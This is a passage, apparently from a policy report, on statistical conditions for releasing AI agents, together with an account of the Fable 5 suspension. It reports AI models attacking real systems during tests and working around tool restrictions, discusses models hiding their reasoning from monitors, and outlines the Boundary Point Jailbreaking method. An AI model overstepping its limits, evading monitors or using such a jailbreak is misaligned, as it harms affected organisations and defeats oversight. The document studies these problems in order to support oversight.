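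Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The models may have attacked because they believed nothing was real, but an experiment by Anthropic counts against that being the only reason. When Anthropic edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that it was now more likely to do real harm. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

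### Behaviour found late or not at all

A forecast can be checked against real use only if someone notices what the model does there. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR and discovered a set that the first search had left out. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

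A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in one of its own tools. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, which is very close to the hypothetical agent's fault. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the world.

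News of one of these incidents took nearly three months to reach the people it affected. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a police form and indicated that it might have information about a murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). All of this happened in the company's own tests and internal work, where problems should be easier to find than in a customer's business.

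Even a developer that monitors the right setting can mismeasure misbehaviour. Some monitors look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave important steps out of that reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. Monitors could then detect less misbehaviour even if the model behaved no better.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute bases this finding on its own tests of leading models before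 release.

Comparing predicted rates with observed ones is a weaker check when the same grader produces both. OpenAI's graders often depend on a model's reasoning to detect deception. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning, the grader will miss more cases both in the simulation and in real use. The two rates would then agree closely, but both would be too low.

### What a condition can require

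Despite that weakness, the most useful condition this evidence supports is to compare predicted and observed rates. Before release, the developer would file the grader's instructions and a predicted rate for each behaviour. After release, it would run the same grader on a sample of real use each month and publish the predicted and observed rates. The sample would have to come from the kind of use the condition covers, because a forecast for ChatGPT cannot support a condition on an agent.

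OpenAI's usual forecasting errors suggest how large a gap to allow between the forecast and the observed rate. If the observed rate were more than five times the forecast, the developer might have to restrict use until it could explain the gap. However, a behaviour could then be four times as common as predicted without anyone having to act, and a developer could avoid restrictions by forecasting high. The condition therefore also needs a limit that does not depend on the forecast. Publishing every forecast would help too, because a regulator could apply a larger safety margin to a developer whose past forecasts had been too low.

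The condition can list the tools the agent had in its tests and limit the agent to them until the developer has tested others. The developer can also check its copy of the environment before relying on it, by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the results with rates already known from real use. If the two differ by a factor of 20, the regulator should disregard the forecast for the new model.

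Rare behaviour calls for a usage cap. The cap could initially limit total use to 1,000 times the size of the test, the largest scale at which Jones and colleagues checked their method. It could then rise as real use supplies more data. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment. A condition could require the developer to act when that probability passes a set value, even if no incident has occurred.

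To deal with evaluation awareness, a regulator could require developers to report, with each propensity finding, how often a detector can tell the test from real use. If the detector identifies nearly every test session, the regulator should give a clean result little weight and allow only a small release at first. A developer that replayed real conversations would have better evidence and could start with a larger release.

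Developers need a deadline for looking for incidents as well as one for reporting them. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that rarely searches its logs will rarely have anything to report. A condition could require developers to search a random sample of their logs every week and give an outside body access to the same records. Developers should also have to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised the written reasoning their monitors read. After such training, monitors may detect fewer incidents only because the reasoning mentions the behaviour less often.

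## Calculating trigger thresholds and usage caps from test results

A limit on failures must be a number before anyone can enforce it, and few AI rules include one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares European, Chinese and American rules and finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. It proposes that a public authority choose the acceptable failure probability and the range of uses it covers, which is a value judgement. A statistical test would then show whether a system's true failure rate is low enough.

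The arithmetic for such a test is mostly old and simple. It applies to the hypothetical agent, which completed 3,000 test tasks without working around a restriction and then performed 1,000,000 tasks a day.

### What a clean test rules out

Call each workaround a failure, and let *p* be the chance of a failure on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test solves

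(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For the agent, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 1,000,000 tasks a day, an agent with a perfect test record could therefore fail up to 1,000 times a day.

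The true rate could be well below the bound, or even zero. But the bound shows how much testing a given limit requires. The regulator in the reactor comparison set a limit of one workaround in 10,000 tasks. To support that limit, the developer would need 30,000 tasks without a workaround, ten times as many as it ran.

A clean test is good evidence against common failures and very weak evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. By this formula, 3,000 clean tasks shift the odds by a factor of about 4.5 in favour of a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. They shift the odds by only 1.5% in favour of a rate of one in 200,000 over one in 100,000.

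The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries, as above, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, the next adds cases where the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, so at a million queries a day, counting gibberish would add about 61,000 failures to its daily total.

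### From failures to flags

The developer cannot read a million tasks a day, so it uses a monitor, another AI model that flags suspicious tasks. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of other tasks.

| Failures a day | Real flags | False flags | Total flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 | 0.8% |
| 125 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 9% |
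| 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 1,799 | 44% |

Even at the highest failure rate that the test allows, most flags are false. When a test looks for something rare, even a tiny false-positive rate is enough to make most of its positive results false. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test for it has a false-positive rate of one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are real.

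The developer might set its trigger threshold at 1,100 flags a day. An agent that never fails will produce about 1,000 a day on average, but the number will vary. For counts of rare, independent events, the standard deviation, which measures this variation, is roughly the square root of the average, so here it is about 32. The threshold is about three standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would set off the trigger on roughly one day in 1,000.

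Each failure adds about 0.8 flags, so it takes 125 failures a day to raise the average by 100 flags, which brings it to the trigger. At that rate the alarm would go off on about half of all days. It would take about 195 failures a day to give a 95% chance of an alarm on any given day. The trigger is still useful, because 125 failures in a million tasks is one in 8,000, a much lower rate than the original test could have ruled out.

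The trigger's weakness is that it depends on a constant false-flag rate. If new customers bring unusual tasks, or the developer updates the monitor, the rate might rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. The monitor would then raise 1,100 flags a day and reach the trigger about half the time, even if the agent never failed. A fall to 0.09% is more dangerous, because the agent could then fail 250 times a day before the average number of flags reached the trigger.

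The developer also cannot measure the false-flag rate well enough before release. In 3,000 test tasks the monitor would raise about three false flags, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.02% and 0.3%. Estimating the rate to within 10% of its true value takes about 400 false flags, which would require about 400,000 tasks. Any trigger based on flags should therefore be provisional until early use provides a baseline.

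A better trigger would count failures that people have confirmed. Reading all 1,000 flags would take 83 hours a day at five minutes each, but reading a random 200 would take 17. If the agent failed ten times a day, that sample would contain at least one failure about 80% of the time. Counting all the flags would almost never reveal a problem that small. The number of confirmed failures also doesn't increase when the monitor becomes oversensitive. Reviewers who read only flags will still miss whatever the monitor misses, so they should also read some unflagged tasks.

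### Daily checks and accumulated evidence

If a trigger gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, a developer that checks it every day for a year has about a 30% chance of at least one. A developer that watches 20 behaviours this way should expect about seven false alarms a year. If a trigger gave a false alarm on 5% of days, the chance of at least one within a month would be nearly 80%. Staff who investigate a series of false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

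The crudest remedy is to divide the tolerated chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, the developer would raise the trigger to about 1,120 flags. This reduces sensitivity only slightly, but each day's count still starts from zero, so evidence doesn't accumulate across days. An agent that fails 50 times a day adds only 40 flags to the daily count. It would cross the original trigger of 1,100 on about one day in 30, so it would typically have failed 1,500 times by the first crossing.

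The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in manufacturing, adds up the evidence from day to day. It compares two possible averages, here λ₀ = 1,000 flags for a normal agent and λ₁ = 1,040 for one that fails 50 times a day. A day with *x* flags gets the score

*s* = *x* ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) = 0.03922*x* − 40

The score is positive if the count fits the higher average better and negative if it fits the lower one better. The developer keeps a running total *S* and follows this rule, where α is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β the tolerated chance of missing a real problem:

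- raise the alarm if *S* ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)
- declare the agent normal if *S* ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))
- otherwise wait for another day's count

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are 4.50 and −2.29. The test would typically take three or four days to clear a normal agent and five or six to catch one that fails 50 times a day.

Wald's test ends with a verdict, whereas a deployed agent keeps working and may get worse next month. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, suits continuous use because it never gives a final all-clear. After each day's count *x*ₜ, the developer calculates

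*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − λ₀ − *K*)

and raises the alarm when *C*ₜ exceeds a limit *H*. The allowance *K* is usually half the increase that the chart should detect, so 20 flags in this case. Good days can bring the total down to zero but no further, so a long run of them cannot hide a later problem. If *H* is 135, the chart will give a false alarm about once in three years, as the simple trigger does. But it will detect 50 failures a day after about a week rather than a month.

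In this invented example, no day's count comes near 1,100.

| Day | Flags | Wald's running total (alarm at 4.50) | CUSUM (alarm above 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,046 | 1.02 | 26 |
| 2 | 1,031 | 1.46 | 37 |
| 3 | 1,052 | 2.72 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,038 | 3.43 | 87 |
| 5 | 1,055 | 4.81, alarm | 122 |
| 6 | 1,041 | Test has ended | 143, alarm |

This sensitivity also means that small errors in the baseline add up. If the false-flag rate rose by just 2% and stayed there, the CUSUM would give a false alarm about once a month. A condition that uses either method on raw flags should require the developer to re-estimate the baseline from reviewed flags after every change to the monitor. It should not let the developer re-estimate the baseline simply because an alarm has gone off, since the new baseline could then include a real rise in failures.

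### Sequential tests for vaccines and drugs

American health agencies have used sequential tests for this kind of problem for two decades. Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal a vaccine's rarest side effects, so the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, looks for them in health records after release. In an early study of a meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, analysts combined data from eight health plans every week and compared the number of adverse events with the number they would expect if the vaccine were harmless.

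Wald's test is awkward here because it requires analysts to specify the increase they are looking for, and nobody knows in advance how much a vaccine might raise a risk. Most programmes therefore use the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. As slides from the Sentinel Initiative (2018), the FDA's system for monitoring medical products, explain, it builds on Wald's test but allows for a range of possible increases. It does so by using whichever increase fits the data best. If analysts observe *c* events and expected a smaller number, μ, the test statistic is

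*c* ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

In the first five days of the example, the monitor raised 5,222 flags against an expected 5,000, which gives a MaxSPRT log-likelihood ratio of 4.86. Wald's test gave a similar value, 4.81, because the developer's assumed increase of 40 flags a day happened to be close to the actual one. MaxSPRT doesn't require the developer to guess the increase, but it needs a different alarm limit. Analysts calculate this limit to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole programme at a chosen level, often 5%.

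Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems that monitor vaccines in near real time, most of them American, and found that 44% used the version of MaxSPRT for counts like these. Only 75% of the studies addressed confounding, in which something other than the vaccine changes the number of events. Most of those did so by adjusting the expected rate. The developer would have to do the same if, for example, customers gave the agent riskier tasks on weekdays. Late data can delay vaccine surveillance, but the developer's logs record each task as it happens.

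According to the Sentinel slides, frequent tests give the best chance of catching a problem early, but fewer tests let a study reach its conclusion sooner. A condition should fix the testing schedule in advance, because otherwise a developer could test daily when it hoped to clear the agent and monthly when it feared an alarm.

An overall count can also hide a problem that affects only some people. Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira (2025) point out in *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* that a drug's effect on risk can vary with patients' characteristics. Suppose that all 50 of the agent's daily failures occur in database work, which makes up 5% of its tasks. That group would normally produce 50 false flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 7. The failures would raise the count to 90, more than five standard deviations above normal, so the problem would be obvious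 on the first day. In the total count, the same failures could go unnoticed for a month. The developer would have to allow for the extra false alarms from monitoring many groups, but in this case the monitoring would be well worth doing.

### Monitoring practice for AI

Few AI products have a plan for monitoring after release, even in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included one. They argue that in most cases clinicians check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. They want each check to be a statistical test with stated rates of false alarms and missed problems.

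Their proposal has two kinds of threshold. One limits how far performance may fall from its level before release:

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

Here *M*₀ is performance before release, *M*₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest acceptable drop. The other threshold is an absolute minimum for *M*₁. Both thresholds are necessary. A limit on the drop alone would let a developer keep using an agent that had always been poor. If the minimum were the only threshold, an excellent agent could deteriorate a long way before anyone had to investigate.

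Dolin and colleagues would first test whether the incoming data had changed, then whether performance had suffered, and then which patients were affected. They limit their argument to predictive models and say their framework does not yet cover language models or agents. They accept that the main obstacle is finding out the right answer, because confirmed diagnoses can be late, expensive or unavailable. Counting confirmed workarounds avoids part of that difficulty, since reviewers need only decide whether the agent broke a restriction, not whether its work was good.

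Rao and colleagues found similar gaps in AI monitoring generally, based on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review or a correction. They asked whether each check should happen on a set date or after a particular event. One thought the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear, and another complained that people ignored the uncertainty in monitoring results. Participants also lacked reliable reference data and found it hard to collect logs from systems spread across many computers.

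Cost and privacy limit how much monitoring a condition can require. Participants said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and some papers in the review warned that privacy promises to business customers could stop a developer from sharing its logs. Whether to read 200 flags or every task is therefore a legal question as well as a financial one, and a regulator should settle it before the agent's customers sign their contracts.

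### Deriving a usage cap

A trigger limits how long a problem can last after it has begun. A usage cap limits how much harm the agent can do while its failure rate is still uncertain. If the regulator tolerates *T* expected failures and the upper bound is 3/*n*, then

cap = *T* ÷ (3/*n*) = *Tn*/3

With 3,000 failure-free tests and a tolerance of five failures, the cap is 5,000 tasks. At full speed, the agent would reach it in about seven minutes. The ceiling suggested earlier, 1,000 times the size of the test, is far looser because it reflects only how far researchers have checked one forecasting method. Where the two limits differ, the stricter one should apply.

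If reviewers check all 5,000 tasks and find no failures, the record grows to 8,000 tasks without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate then falls to 3/8,000, or 0.0375%, and the next cap is about 13,300 tasks. Each stage without a failure multiplies the record by 8/3.

| Clean tasks so far | Upper bound on failure rate | Cap for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 8,000 | 0.0375% | 13,300 |
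| 21,300 | 0.014% | 35,600 |
| 56,900 | 0.0053% | 94,800 |
| 151,700 | 0.0020% | 252,800 |
| 404,500 | 0.00074% | 674,200 |
| 1,078,800 | 0.00028% | 1,798,000 |

After six clean stages, the cap is larger than a full day's use. A developer could apply the cap by admitting a few customers at a time, much as some developers already restrict who may use their most capable models.

A failure lowers the next cap but need not end the release. If reviewers find one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and if they find two, it becomes 6.30. One failure in the first 8,000 tasks would reduce the next cap from 13,300 to about 8,400. The regulator also has to base the tolerance on the severity of the harm, since five deleted databases are much worse than five needless searches in the wrong folder. The tolerance of five is an average, so if the true failure rate were at the bound, there would still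 be about a 3% chance of ten or more failures within the cap.

Engineers have developed a stricter version of this method for self-driving vehicles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) defines a fleet's confidence horizon as how much further it can drive with a given chance, say 95%, of having no accident. If the agent's rate were at the bound from the rule of three, its horizon at 95% would be only 51 tasks.

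Bishop and colleagues obtain longer horizons by factoring in engineers' confidence, before operation began, that the system had no dangerous fault. With 92% confidence, the horizon is five times the past clean operation, or 15,000 tasks for the agent. With 50% confidence, it is a fifth, or 600 tasks. The long horizon therefore comes mostly from the prior confidence. Being 92% confident that an AI agent will never work around a restriction seems hard to justify, and Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence even for self-driving cars sold to the public.

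A cap should be set in tasks rather than months because usage can grow. After one clean year, a horizon of five times past operation lasts five more years if a fleet of cars stays the same size. If the fleet adds cars at a steady rate, it does the same amount of driving in √(5 + 1) − 1 = 1.45 years, or about a year and a half. Use of a popular AI product can grow much faster than a fleet of cars.

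One reasonable objection to basing caps on an upper bound is that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further decisions, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns. Suppose an older agent is known to fail once in 2,000 tasks, and a new one has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. The new agent's upper bound is one in 1,000, which is worse than the older agent's actual rate, so a regulator comparing the two figures would keep the older agent in use. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, the new agent's expected rate is about one in 3,000, which makes it the better choice. A different neutral assumption gives one in 6,000.

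Drug safety has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for the rule of three when a side effect has appeared only after approval, which can make the side effect look more common than it is. The upper bound is still the right basis for a first cap because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. A regulator choosing between two agents should compare best estimates as well as upper bounds.

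### What the calculation assumes

The test tasks have to resemble the real ones, but the evidence on forecasts gives good reason to doubt that they will. The problem shrinks after the first stage, because most of the record then comes from actual use. It returns whenever the developer admits a new kind of customer, since a record of the agent's work for accountants is weak evidence of how it will behave for network engineers.

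The tasks also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests were 300 tasks in ten near-identical versions each, they might provide little more evidence than 300 tests. The upper bound would then be about 1% and the first cap 500 tasks. A long clean record can mean that failures are rare or that the tasks tend to succeed together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a record with some failures can eventually support great confidence, because a long run of successes after the failures makes it less likely that the results were linked.

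Reviewers have to find every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers miss some failures, the developer should count fewer tasks. For example, if people read only what the monitor flags, and the monitor catches 80% of failures, 5,000 tasks count as 4,000. The record is then 7,000 tasks, and the next cap is about 11,700 instead of 13,300.

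That small reduction saves a lot of work. Reviewers would read about five flags in the first stage instead of 5,000 tasks. Reviewing every task in all six stages would take about 90,000 hours at five minutes each. The developer must first measure the 80% by planting known failures that are as hard to spot as real ones. If the monitor can't detect one type of workaround, even a million tasks would provide no evidence about it.

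The agent has to stay the same as well. An update could make the old record irrelevant, but a developer that discarded it every few weeks would never get beyond the early stages. Work on self-driving vehicles offers a limited compromise. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to a somewhat easier setting and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its safety from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Adding more old evidence beyond that makes almost no difference. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes other methods that carry evidence from one version to the next, some by assuming that the change was an improvement. An AI developer would have to show that its update was an improvement, since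 an update can increase an agent's skills and also make it less likely to respect restrictions.

Finally, the calculation treats each bound as the only one. A 95% bound will be too low up to 5% of the time. If the first failure ended the release for good, that would remain the overall risk, because each clean record contains all the earlier ones. But most developers would correct the agent and try again. A developer that started a new record after every failure could have a 40% chance of getting at least one bound that is too low in ten attempts. The risk also grows if the developer keeps the old record and recalculates the bound after each failure, since it then has several chances to stop when the bound happens to be low.

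The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among all the bounds the developer plans to calculate. If there are ten, each gets 0.5%, and the 3 in the formula becomes ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3. The first cap falls from 5,000 tasks to about 2,800, and the agent needs nine clean stages instead of six to reach a million tasks. Three extra stages are a modest burden for a product whose use grows this quickly. Restarts should count towards the ten, or a developer could avoid the correction by calling each attempt a new release.

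### When one failure is too many

This method doesn't work if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Suppose a failure could kill many people, and the regulator will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of one during the whole release. If the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001 per task, the cap is 0.001 ÷ 0.001, or one task. To allow a million tasks at the same overall risk, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

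Other industries have faced the same problem. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. No feasible amount of test flying could show that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

A trigger that counts incidents comes too late here, as it would with biological weapons. If the monitor can block an action before it takes effect, an 80% catch rate removes 80% of the risk, which is useful but far from enough.

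Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of safety once the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Skilled attacks can be far more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Those two percentages are hard to know for a real attack, since testers have few models that they know to be safe.

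Doubt about the safety argument also limits what any calculation can establish. Strigini (2025) imagines an argument that the chance of an accident is one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. Lowering the one-in-ten-million figure would change almost nothing. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. If the backup limited the risk to one in 10,000, the overall figure would fall to about one in 100,000.

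For an AI agent, a backup might be a barrier that does not depend on how the agent behaves. An agent without the password to a power station's controls cannot misuse them through that account, whatever its failure rate. A condition can require the developer to keep the barrier in place and an outsider to test it every day. It can also suspend the agent as soon as a test shows a gap, without waiting for a failure. Someone can count attempts to get past the barrier, and these may happen often enough for a trigger threshold to work.

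## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

The classifiers around Claude Fable 5 were also a barrier separate from the model. Three days after the model's release in June 2026, the US government acted on a report that someone had bypassed them. Anthropic had predicted at launch that people would find jailbreaks, but it had not agreed with the government on how serious a jailbreak would have to be to take the model off the market. The two had to negotiate this while the model was offline.

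### From a list of partners to a public release

In April, a finding about a model's capabilities had led to a limit on its users. Anthropic spent several weeks using an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws that software makers did not know about. The model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model worked almost entirely without human guidance and wrote many exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to attack a system.

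Anthropic did not release the model to the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A list of approved organisations is one of the easiest conditions to check, but the rule for ending the restriction was much vaguer. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, but it named no test they had to pass. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The safeguards may well have improved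 that fast, but without a stated standard, outsiders could not tell whether they had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its requirements.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, and released the same model with them to everyone else as Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Fable 5 with its classifiers running scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

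The safeguards did well in testing, but not perfectly. An outside bug bounty, which paid people to attack the classifiers, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and Fable complied with none. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports a more serious result, that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to long agent tasks within days.

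The institute had already developed a powerful method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February. An attacker normally learns little from a refusal, because it doesn't show how close the attempt came. As CNAS explains the method, the attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through. The attacker uses the share that succeeds as a score and changes the attack text to raise it, then gradually removes the distortions until undistorted harmful prompts get through as well.

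Anthropic accepted that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time, and began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks. This was a reasonable plan for finding jailbreaks, but it included no criteria for which ones would lead Anthropic to restrict or withdraw the model.

### The order of 12 June

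Researchers at Amazon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company resisted.

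At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Any condition that depends on who is using a model can force the same kind of full suspension unless the developer can verify its users before the condition takes effect.

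Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026, based on a copy seen by Reuters). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the government's testing body. The bureau had not consulted other departments because this kind of letter did not require it.

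The government had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had said in April that these abilities could do severe damage if misused, and the safeguards were the main thing stopping the public from using them. Officials who heard of a gap in the safeguards could not know at once how large it was, and a method that unlocks one blocked task may help unlock others. If they waited for evidence of an attack, they might act too late.

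Anthropic disputed how much the report showed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

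Those comparisons rely on Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong interest in the result. They do have some outside support. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* agreed that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. But Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its first statement and disclosed it on 30 June. The company called the technique a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, although its own list of tasks that Fable should block includes developing exploits.

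The legal basis was doubtful too. The Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology. As Reddie explains, export controls usually cover things that cross a border, but the model's weights stayed in the United States and foreign users only had remote access. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. If so, the approval gave Anthropic little protection, because it did not settle what new evidence would justify withdrawing it.

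Anthropic's most persuasive argument was that developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. Later tests support this. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to break four models' safeguards reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A rule against any jailbreak would have removed those two models first. It would also have ignored how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, which may be far less with a weaker model.

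### The terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but the government limited who could use it, as Anthropic had in April.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases; CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In his own public statement,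 Lutnick said only that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

The 99% figure is not a full finding because Anthropic did not state how many attempts it covers. At exactly 99%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also does not cover other techniques.

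Anthropic made four commitments to the government and separately promised to respond to the most severe jailbreaks. The table breaks down these commitments, the separate promise and the new classifier by the six parts of a condition.

| Commitment | Quantity | Threshold | Period or exposure | Source of data | Who reports or decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
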